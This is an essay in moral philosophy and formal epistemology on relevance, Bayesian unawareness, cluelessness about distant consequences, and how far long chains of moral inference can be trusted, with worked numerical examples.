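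The second step draws on work by Horgan and John Tienson, who argued in 1996 that the mind must have background information built into its standing structure, since it couldn't retrieve each piece separately. They were inspired by connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units whose connections change with learning. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason*, a University of Maryland thesis, disputes Fodor's related claim that computers can't model the mind's most interesting activities. It argues that Fodor relies on a standard of rationality that nobody could meet. If people don't consider everything relevant, a model of a person doesn't have to either. But we would still need to explain why people's guesses about relevance are as good as they are.

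Language models offer a partial explanation. They can identify most of the considerations that philosophers list for a dilemma, although nobody has given them a list of what matters. For each word in a text, a typical language model calculates how much weight to give the words before it, and its general knowledge is spread across billions of numbers adjusted during training. All of this runs on ordinary computers, which is strong evidence against the view that no computation could pick out relevant facts. The evidence is incomplete, though, because whoever writes a dilemma has already left out most of the irrelevant facts.

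Horgan and Timmons can accept this result, since their second step concerns explicit rules, and language models descend from the networks that inspired Horgan and Tienson. But language models are a problem for the fourth step. Like a human brain, a trained model is finite, so a complete description of it would determine its verdicts, even though nobody gave it exceptionless moral principles. A finite description may therefore fit a mind's judgements even if the mind contains no explicit principles.

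How people make moral judgments also doesn't settle whether an exceptionless principle determines what is right. A strong chess player recognises good moves without applying such a principle. Yet chess has an exact rule for finding the best move, which is to trace every possible continuation and choose the move that guarantees the best result. Studying how players think wouldn't reveal whether such a rule exists. Horgan and Timmons could reply that what is right depends on what competent people would judge, but they would have to defend that view separately.

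Horgan and Timmons's argument works better as a reply to generalists. McKeever and Ridge, according to Tsu, argue that practical wisdom would be impossible unless a finite and manageable set of rules governed moral perception. If people can learn to judge well without such rules, practical wisdom is no evidence that the rules exist. Horgan and Timmons keep defeasible principles, but they think the exceptions are too varied for any exceptionless principle to capture.

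### Why a Bayesian can't prepare for the unimagined

Even a perfect method for finding relevant beliefs would find only beliefs that you have. Suppose an official wants to reduce malaria in a village, either by spraying a marsh or by giving out bed nets. She has a credence of 2/3 that spraying will prevent most cases, worth 100, and 1/3 that it will change nothing, worth 0. The expected value of spraying is about 67, and she values giving out bed nets at 40, so she plans to spray. It hasn't occurred to her that the spray might poison the fish the villagers eat.

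A Bayesian represents beliefs as credences and revises them by a rule called conditionalisation. When you learn A, your new credence in B should be:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) ÷ P(A)

The official can't apply this rule to news about the fish, because she has no earlier credence that the spray would poison them. Giving that possibility a credence of zero wouldn't help, because the formula would then require dividing by zero. Her existing credences also add up to 1, which leaves nothing for a new possibility. Steele and Stefánsson explain in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that ordinary learning changes credences over a fixed set of possibilities, whereas becoming aware of something new changes the set.

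### A place for "something else"

One repair is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else happens", from the start. Suppose the official gives it a credence of 0.1 and reduces the other two to 0.6 and 0.3. If the catch-all has value *v*, the expected value of spraying is:

(0.6 × 100) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.1 × *v*) = 60 + 0.1*v*

Spraying is better than bed nets only if *v* is above −200. If the surprise turns out to be poisoned fish, worth −300, the total is 30 and she should choose the nets. If the spray unexpectedly prevents a second disease, worth 150, the total is 75 and she should spray. The catch-all covers both outcomes, so she can't work out *v* from its description.

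She might base the credence on experience, as the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin propose. If one in ten earlier projects had a major effect that nobody had foreseen, 0.1 is a reasonable figure. She could also average the values of those past surprises, but this helps only if the next one is likely to resemble them. An economist might infer from her choices what value she places on the unknown, but that would measure how much she fears surprises, not how bad they will be. Bed nets can have unforeseen effects too, so they need their own catch-all.

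Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all always makes sense. To define "none of the above", a person seems to need some grasp of all the possibilities, including those she can't describe. They concede that people can have credences in vague propositions, and object mainly to the idea that rationality requires a catch-all. For the official, "a serious effect that isn't on my list" seems clear enough to be given a rough credence, but assigning it a value is harder.

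### Making room for a new possibility

Another approach is to wait until a new possibility comes to mind and then revise the old credences by a rule. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, model how a person's beliefs change as awareness grows. Their rule, which they also call reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old credences the same. For two incompatible possibilities A and B that each had some positive credence:

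P(A) ÷ P(B) = P⁺(A) ÷ P⁺(B)

P is the credence before the person becomes aware of the new possibility, and P⁺ is the credence afterwards. The official originally thought success twice as likely as no effect, so she must still think so after considering the fish. But the rule doesn't specify how much credence she should give to the fish being poisoned. If she gives it 0.04, the other credences become 0.64 and 0.32, and spraying is worth 64 − 12 = 52. If she gives it 0.1, they become 0.6 and 0.3, and spraying is worth only 30. Both revisions satisfy the rule, but spraying is better than bed nets only under the first.

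Steele and Stefánsson argue that rational people sometimes break the rule. Suppose your partner claims to be working late, and you then see her entering your best friend's house. You conclude they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. You now think an affair is less likely than you did before, relative to the possibility that they are simply good friends.

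We can add numbers to see why the ratio changes. Suppose that before the sighting you had a credence of 0.02 in an affair and 0.98 in friendship. You thought an affair would lead to such a lie and visit with probability 0.5, but could think of hardly any reason for friends to behave like this, so you put that probability at 0.001. After the sighting, your credence in an affair should be:

(0.02 × 0.5) ÷ (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91

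Once you think of the party, you might raise the probability that friends would behave like this to 0.05. The same calculation then gives a credence of about 0.17 in an affair. Thinking of the party has corrected your estimate of how well friendship explains what you saw, rather than just taking some credence from each of the old possibilities.

Defenders of reverse Bayesianism can say that you first become aware of the party and keep the old ratio, and then learn that the party is relevant. Steele and Stefánsson find the second stage artificial, because no further information prompts it. A more modest rule would preserve your old credences only on the assumption that none of the new possibilities is true. This rule works in the party example, because if you could rule out the party, you would go back to suspecting an affair.

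The modest rule fails when a new distinction divides up the old possibilities. In another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, you are wondering whether the foreign-language film at a cinema is a thriller or a comedy, and then realise that its language could be easy or difficult. You think the owner would choose a film with easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely. Easy and difficult films together cover everything you had considered before, so you can't set the new possibilities aside. The rule therefore forbids any change to your old credences, even though raising your credence in a thriller seems reasonable. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no part of a person's credences is always safe from revision when awareness grows.

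### The chance that the argument is wrong

Someone who can't list what they have overlooked can still estimate how often people overlook something important. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply this idea to scientific arguments that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The scientists have estimated only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. The overall probability is:

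P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the scientists' figure is one in a billion, the chance of a flaw in their argument is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. Then:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001001

This is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the scientists' figure. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that they have made a mistake.

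A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many other papers have flaws that don't require retraction. The flaw may be in the theory, the model based on it or the calculations. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

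It is harder to estimate the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If that chance were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only about two in a billion, so the thousandfold increase depends on a guess. Ord and colleagues accept that their figures are crude, but point out that when the original estimate is tiny, almost any plausible figure for the flawed case will raise it.

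One might also object that this doubt never ends, since any new argument could be flawed too. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments reduce the doubt but can't remove it. Suppose two independent arguments both support the one-in-a-billion figure, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw. The chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk of catastrophe in that case is one in a thousand, the possibility that both are flawed adds only one in a billion to the total risk. Two arguments that rely on the same mistaken assumption wouldn't give this protection.

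The same reasoning applies to moral models that calculate risks. If designers estimate that a care robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of leaving a patient in danger, they should worry mainly about dangers missing from their model. The formula is easier to use here than the official's catch-all because the bad outcome is known and only its cause is unknown. But it doesn't help with outcomes that nobody can describe or evaluate.

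### Clueless about distant effects

Any theory that judges acts by all their consequences must account for an enormous number of unknown outcomes. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose descendants will include Hitler. Even trivial acts can affect who is born by changing when people meet and conceive children. These effects spread through later generations, so the foreseeable consequences of an act may be a tiny part of the total.

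Hilary Greaves argued in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many of these effects needn't trouble us. If you have no more reason to expect the rescued child's descendants to include a tyrant than a great benefactor, the two possibilities cancel out in expected value, and saving her life is still a reason for the rescue. Greaves thinks the difficult cases are those in which we have reasons on both sides and can't weigh them. Preventing malaria, for example, may affect population growth, which may help or harm later generations. Suppose giving out bed nets has a direct benefit of 10, and the value of its later effects could be anywhere from −50 to 50 under reasonable assumptions. The total could be anywhere from −40 to 60, and the evidence doesn't favour a single figure.

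DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that unawareness makes this problem pervasive. The argument concerns impartial altruism, which judges acts by how they affect everyone, however distant. It has three premises:

1. To prefer one act to another on these grounds, you need reason to expect that an ideally informed and capable version of yourself would assign it the higher expected value.
2. If your understanding of the consequences is too coarse, you have no reason to expect this of either act.
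3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any act is in fact that coarse.

So impartial altruism never justifies preferring one act to another. DiGiovanni thinks compassion and rules against dishonesty can still guide us. You could rescue the child out of compassion, but you couldn't claim that the rescue was better for the world as a whole.

The simplest reply is that unknown good and bad effects cancel out, like the tyrant and the benefactor. DiGiovanni answers that discovering one effect changes what we should expect of the others. An official who learns that a spray poisons fish has reason to suspect that it harms other animals too. Before the discovery, it could still have been reasonable to expect good and bad surprises equally. But people have already made many such discoveries, so they can't simply assume that the effects they don't know about are as likely to be good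 as bad.

Greaves and William MacAskill reply that unawareness is no deeper a problem than ordinary uncertainty, since in both cases we lack information and must still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni answers that under ordinary uncertainty we can at least specify the outcomes we are trading off. The official's catch-all supports DiGiovanni, because the official could estimate how likely a surprise was but not how good or bad it would be.

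Other critics think the argument would also undermine everyday decisions, which people make without precise models or complete lists of outcomes. DiGiovanni responds that our understanding is too coarse only when the comparison between acts depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an essay written in reply, objects that it is unclear where this line falls, and that in at least some contrived situations a person could justifiably prefer one act. Planning a village's malaria programme may still differ from predicting its effects in a million years, even if the line is unclear. But the unclear line makes it much harder to defend the claim that our understanding is too coarse for every choice.

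One could also reject the first premise and set aside the consequences one is clueless about. The foreseeable benefits of saving the child would then decide the matter. DiGiovanni thinks this would arguably lead altruists to favour causes with nearer effects. Anyone who adopts this approach has to explain why an impartial person may leave out distant people who matter just as much.

*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, another reply, accepts that unawareness is a serious challenge but argues that we should start with the reasons for and against particular acts rather than an estimate of the whole world's welfare. The child's danger is then a reason to rescue her, whatever her descendants may do. This reason can justify the rescue, but the altruist still can't claim to know that the rescue is best for everyone.

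## How far can a chain of moral inferences be trusted?

Showing that rescuing the child is best for the world as a whole would require a long argument about her descendants and everyone they might affect. More modest moral arguments can also take dozens of steps, each of which looks safe. Long arguments take computation to trace, and they can also fail because small doubts about the steps add up. How quickly the doubts add up depends on whether we represent them with probabilities, membership degrees or default rules.

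### Adding up doubts

Suppose a moral argument has twenty premises and is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if all its premises are. If you have a credence of 0.95 in each premise and the premises are independent, the probability that all twenty are true is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent.

Premises often aren't independent, but a theorem associated with the logician Ernest Adams covers every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the first proof to Suppes in 1966. Call 1 minus a claim's probability its uncertainty. Then, for any valid argument:

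uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ sum of the uncertainties of the premises

In *The Logic of Uncertainty*, Edgington (1995) explains the theorem with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. If you lay both lengthwise in the box, they must overlap by at least 0.7. The lengths represent the probabilities of two premises, and the overlap represents the probability that both are true. Uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.2 can therefore produce an uncertainty of at most 0.3.

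Two premises that are each 99 per cent likely therefore guarantee a conclusion that is at least 98 per cent likely. But twenty premises at 95 per cent have a total uncertainty of 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. In a lottery with twenty tickets and one winner, for example, each ticket has a 95 per cent chance of losing, but the premises "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on together entail that every ticket will lose, which is certainly false. If the twenty premises were instead certain to be all true or all false together, the conclusion would be at least 95 per cent likely.

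An argument is safer when some of its premises can replace others. For example, one stage of an argument against eating meat might require only that farming harms animals or that it harms the climate. Suppose there are ten such stages, each with two alternative premises that are each 95 per cent likely. A refined version of the theorem gives each premise half its usual weight, so the conclusion is at least 50 per cent likely. If all the premises are independent, the conclusion is about 97.5 per cent likely.

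An argument's conclusion may be likely on other grounds even when its premises are probably not all true. The conclusion's probability is the probability that every premise is true plus the probability that a premise is false but the conclusion is true anyway, as in Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments.

An argument's length weakens it most when its conclusion is surprising, because surprising conclusions have little other support. Suppose a philosopher derives your duty to rescue the child from twenty independent premises about social contracts, and the probability that all twenty are true is 0.36. If you would still be 90 per cent sure of that duty after finding a false premise, your credence in it should be 0.36 + (0.9 × 0.64), or about 0.94. If the same sort of argument concludes that you must give away nearly everything you own, and you would have only a 10 per cent credence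 in that after finding a false premise, your credence should be about 0.42.

### A hundred nearly true steps

Fuzzy logic gives several answers about length. Suppose it is completely true that you may kill one person to save a billion. A hundred conditionals then lead down to much smaller numbers, each of the form "if you may kill one to save this many, you may kill one to save somewhat fewer". Each conditional is true to at least degree 0.99. The lowest degree of truth that the last claim could have depends on the fuzzy "and":

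| Operator | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz (add and subtract 1) | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Product (multiply) | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| Gödel (take the minimum) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With the Łukasiewicz operator, each step can lower the guarantee for the conclusion by 0.01, so a hundred steps can reduce it to 0. Stout (2005), in *primer on vagueness*, works through a similar chain with a thousand steps of 0.999, where the guarantee also falls to 0. With the Gödel operator, the guarantee equals the lowest value among the steps, however long the chain is.

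Gödel's logic has a stricter conditional than Łukasiewicz's, so it may not make long chains as safe as it seems to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "if A then B" is completely true in Gödel's logic when B is at least as true as A, and otherwise only as true as B. Suppose the degrees of permissibility fall evenly from 1 to 0 over the hundred steps. In Łukasiewicz's logic, every conditional is true to degree 0.99. In Gödel's logic, the conditional that leads from 0.5 to 0.49 is true only to degree 0.49, and the last one, from 0.01 to 0, is completely false.

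So anyone who uses Gödel's logic must accept that at least one step in this series is not nearly true. The choice of operator determines whether the fault lies in the accumulation of small losses or in particular steps, and nothing in the moral case itself determines which operator to choose.

### Why "normally" doesn't chain

A chain of default rules can fail after only two steps. Penguins are birds, and birds normally fly, but it doesn't follow that penguins normally fly. Suppose 990 of 1,000 birds can fly and the other ten are the only penguins. Then every penguin is a bird and 99 per cent of birds can fly, but no penguin can.

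The pond case has the same structure. Rescuing the child breaks a promise, and breaking a promise is normally wrong, but rescuing a drowning child isn't normally wrong.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about uncertainties, which requires all the probabilities to come from the same state of information. When you learn that Tweety, the bird in the earlier example, is a penguin, that state changes and you have to withdraw the claim that Tweety flies. Adams (1965), in *The Logic of Conditionals*, identifies this as the danger in applying ordinary logic to "if" sentences. The inference is unsafe when learning the "if" part of the conclusion would make you give up a premise.

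Horty's default logic lets rules chain, but a more specific rule can break the chain. If Tweety is a penguin and the logic has a rule that birds fly but no rule about penguins, it follows that Tweety flies. A moral argument with ten default steps therefore needs a good list of exceptions for each step. Checking the original case after every step also helps, because if someone breaks a promise in order to rescue a person, calling the act "breaking a promise" leaves out the rescue, which makes it an exception.

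### From an hour of agony to a very long ache

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin use chains of small steps to argue that "better than" isn't transitive. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* sets out their argument, known as a spectrum argument, in three claims:

1. Any unpleasant experience is better than one that is only a little less intense but lasts much longer.
2. Unpleasant experiences form a range of distinguishable intensities, from extreme pain to very mild discomfort.
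3. Very mild discomfort for any length of time is better than extreme pain for a significant time.

Suppose a series of experiences starts with an hour of agony, and each later one is 10 per cent less intense than the one before and lasts twice as long. By claim 1, each is better than the next. After forty steps, the experience is an ache about 1.5 per cent as intense as the agony, but it lasts 125 million years. If "better than" is transitive, the hour of agony is better than the ache. If an hour counts as a significant time, claim 3 implies that the ache is better.

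Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve object that the general argument is invalid. It could fail, for example, if the steps shrink. If intensity falls from 100 to 90, then to 85, then to 82.5, with each drop half the previous one, it never goes below 80 and so never reaches a mild ache. Fixing every step at 10 per cent avoids this problem, but it requires a stronger version of claim 1, that a drop of that size is never worth a doubling of the duration.

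Rachels and Temkin reject transitivity. Temkin suggests that different factors can matter in different comparisons, so duration may decide between two pains of similar intensity, while intensity decides between agony and an ache. Dietrich and List's relational properties could represent this dependence on what is being compared.

Edgington uses an example to show why transitivity matters. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that Mary will outscore John in a test, and 80 per cent sure that John will outscore Sue. You must then be at least 70 per cent sure that Mary will outscore Sue. But if your predictions are about who will beat whom at tennis, you can consistently think that Mary has no chance against Sue. If "better than" works like "beats at tennis", a chain of comparisons doesn't show how the first item compares with the last. And if all three claims are true, each of the forty-one pains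 is worse than some other one, so there is no least bad one to choose.

Another response is to keep transitivity and reject one step in the chain. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *lexicality a variety of possible views* describes Justin Klocksiem's proposal that there is a threshold between discomfort and "genuine pain". A 10 per cent drop seems too small to matter so much. The Center replies that a very slight change already matters that much at the bottom of the scale, since a barely unpleasant state is worse than any amount of a neutral one. This comparison helps less than it seems to, because an ache has badness that can add up and a neutral state has none.

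We also have a psychological reason to doubt the steps. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example* proposes that when people compare neighbouring pains, they ignore the difference in intensity because the intensities seem similar, and decide by duration. Such an error wouldn't cancel out over the series, because people would make it in the same direction forty times. The forty ignored differences add up to nearly the whole difference in intensity between agony and an ache.

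The third response is to accept that the ache is worse. If you multiply intensity by duration, each step makes the total 1.8 times as large, and the ache is about 16 billion times as bad as the hour of agony. People who accept this can say that nobody can imagine 125 million years, so our intuition about the ache is unreliable. This response and the appeal to similarity each explain away one intuition as a bias without showing that the remaining intuition is sound.

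If you are certain of transitivity and 97.5 per cent sure of each of the forty steps, the steps' uncertainties add up to 1. By the theorem about uncertainties, you can then be certain that the ache is better than the agony without contradicting yourself, just as you can expect each lottery ticket to lose while knowing that one will win. If you are 99 per cent sure of each step, the total is 0.4, so you must be at least 60 per cent sure that the agony is better.

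Rachels and Temkin can reply that the forty steps are all instances of one principle, claim 1. If you are 97.5 per cent sure of that principle, you must be at least as sure of the conclusion, however many steps there are. The reply is good if you have independent grounds for the principle. But if you believe the principle only because each comparison seems right, your conviction that the ache is better also counts against it.

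Degrees of truth don't settle whether such a chain can be trusted either. Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, considers the view that enough torture is worse than any amount of mild headache. Suppose a series of pains runs from torture to mild headache, each slightly milder than the last. In ordinary logic, if "at least as bad as" is transitive and ranks every pair, the view implies that somewhere in the series enough of one pain is worse than any amount of the next. With degrees of truth, transitivity can be defined in many ways. Knutsson examines ten and proves that some make the argument valid while others don't. Almost all the versions that make it valid seem intuitively problematic to him, although a few might be acceptable.

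### Hume's doubt about his own reasoning

A longer chain begins when you ask how reliable your reasoning is. Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), argues that this question would destroy every belief if we followed reason alone:

1. People make mistakes even in arithmetic, so you should adjust your confidence in any conclusion to your record of getting such things right.
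2. Your estimate of that record may also be mistaken, which gives you a further doubt.
3. Your estimate of this further doubt may be mistaken too, and so on without end.
4. Each new doubt weakens the original belief, so eventually nothing remains of it.

Hume didn't think anyone could lose all their beliefs in this way. He concluded that belief depends on custom and feeling, which keep us from following the argument to its end.

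The standard reply is that checking your reliability can increase your confidence. If you estimate that you solve 95 per cent of equations correctly, and your records show 97 per cent, you have less reason to doubt your answer than before. Millican (2018) traces this reply to Thomas Reid in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*.

Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, add a mathematical objection. Many readers took Hume to be multiplying probabilities below 1, which usually leads to 0 if you continue for ever. But an answer can be right even if your assessment of it was wrong, so each stage must also count the chance of being right despite a mistake. In their example, a claim has a probability of 0.9 if the next claim in the series is true and 0.5 if it is false. Each further doubt then changes the probability of the original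 belief as follows:

0.9, 0.86, 0.844, … → 5/6

The belief's probability never falls below about 83 per cent, and each more distant doubt has less effect. With other starting values, further doubts can raise the probability. Hume's conclusion would follow if the 0.5 were 0, so that a mistake at any stage left no chance of being right.

Millican goes further and denies that reason obliges us to continue the series. Suppose an error in an equation will cost you $1,000. If you know that you are right 95 per cent of the time, insurance is worth up to $50 to you. Checking this estimate could make sense if you had often made such estimates and found them 3 percentage points too high. But hardly anyone has records of how accurately they estimate their own reliability, so they have no evidence to reason from at further levels.

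This seems to answer the endless regress decisively, but the first doubt remains. A student can learn from a teacher's marks how often she solves equations correctly. There is no agreed set of correct answers for moral judgements, so it is hard to say whether someone gets 95 per cent of them right or 60.

### One long argument or many perspectives

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), the charity evaluator's co-founder Holden Karnofsky contrasts two ways of making a decision. Sequence thinking means combining your best guess on every question into one model and accepting its conclusion. Cluster thinking means considering several perspectives separately and limiting the influence of the less certain ones, however large the benefits they imply.

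Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that funds research towards space colonisation. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each could save per dollar, then reduces the estimates to allow for error. In his example, two reductions of 50 per cent leave the vaccine charity with a quarter of its original figure, while reductions of 95, 75, 80 and 95 per cent leave the space charity with one part in 8,000. Even after these large reductions, the space charity wins if its original figure was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's. A cluster thinker notes that the calculation favours space research but gives the calculation little weight because it is so speculative, and chooses vaccination because expert opinion and the record of similar charities support it.

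He gives several reasons to prefer cluster thinking for final decisions. One mistake can ruin a long calculation. Someone might give each of ten conditions for success a probability of 50 to 80 per cent when the real probability of one is 1 in 100,000. Successful forecasters usually combine several models and don't let an extreme one dominate. Someone who is drunk and has an ingenious argument for jumping from a height should distrust it even if they can't find the flaw. Lowering their estimate of the jump's value to allow for error wouldn't protect them much, because they would be drunk when they decided how far to lower it.

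Cluster thinking has drawbacks, some of which Karnofsky acknowledges. It can give "this charity is better run" as much weight as "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important", which is a mistake if the second claim is true. He admits he hasn't defined robustness precisely, though he roughly means the chance that a view would survive further information and thought. He also thinks that sequence thinking makes assumptions easier to criticise and produces more new ideas, and that the world needs more sequence thinking.

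In ethics, the most serious problem with cluster thinking is that its perspectives may share an error. In Kant's time, custom, expert opinion and most people's intuitions all supported the view that husbands were superior to their wives. A cluster thinker would have counted these as three perspectives in its favour, though they were hardly independent, while a short argument from Kant's own principle supported the opposite conclusion. Karnofsky concedes that giving weight to what seems normal can encourage conformity. A sequence thinker could also include several routes to an outcome, and the possibility of a missing factor, in a single model. The case for cluster thinking is therefore strongest when nobody knows how to model the likely mistakes, and weakest when the perspectives have a common source.

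### What protects long proofs

Mathematicians trust proofs with thousands of steps, although they make mistakes too. *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* (2020) points out that if each step has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error, a proof with more than 700 steps probably contains at least one.

That paper's explanation is that a proof is usually a network rather than a single line. Using data from machine-aided proofs, it shows that paths between two claims get weaker as they get longer, but the number of different paths grows. If five independent paths each have a 50 per cent chance of being sound, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one is. *Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020) reaches a similar result with Bayes's rule. Each further path makes a theorem more probable if mathematicians would be more likely to accept the path's claims if the theorem were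 true than if it were false. Paths in real proofs often share steps, so the gain is smaller than it would be with independent paths.

Mathematicians also check one another. Hume observed that a mathematician's confidence grows each time he goes over a proof, grows more when his friends approve, and is greatest when the learned world agrees. Pelc (2014) argues in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* that social and psychological factors matter because a full formal derivation of an ordinary proof would be far too long to give anyone confidence. That length is no longer a problem when someone has written out the proof for a computer, which can check every step.

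Moral philosophers can use some of these protections. They can recheck their arguments and publish them for opponents to criticise, though they rarely reach the agreement that mathematicians do. A computer could check whether a moral argument is valid, but not whether a slightly milder pain that lasts twice as long is worse. Different moral theories can also support the same conclusion, as utilitarian, Kantian and contractualist arguments do for rescuing the child. But philosophers have adjusted all three theories to fit cases like this one, so the theories' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent proofs.

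Mathematicians also test the intermediate results of a proof, and this works quite well in ethics. Halfway through the forty steps from agony to the ache, the pain is about an eighth as intense as the agony and lasts 120 years. Most people would probably agree that this is worse than an hour of agony, even without relying on the first twenty steps. Anyone who agrees but still thinks the final ache is better than the agony should look for the mistake in the last twenty steps or in transitivity.
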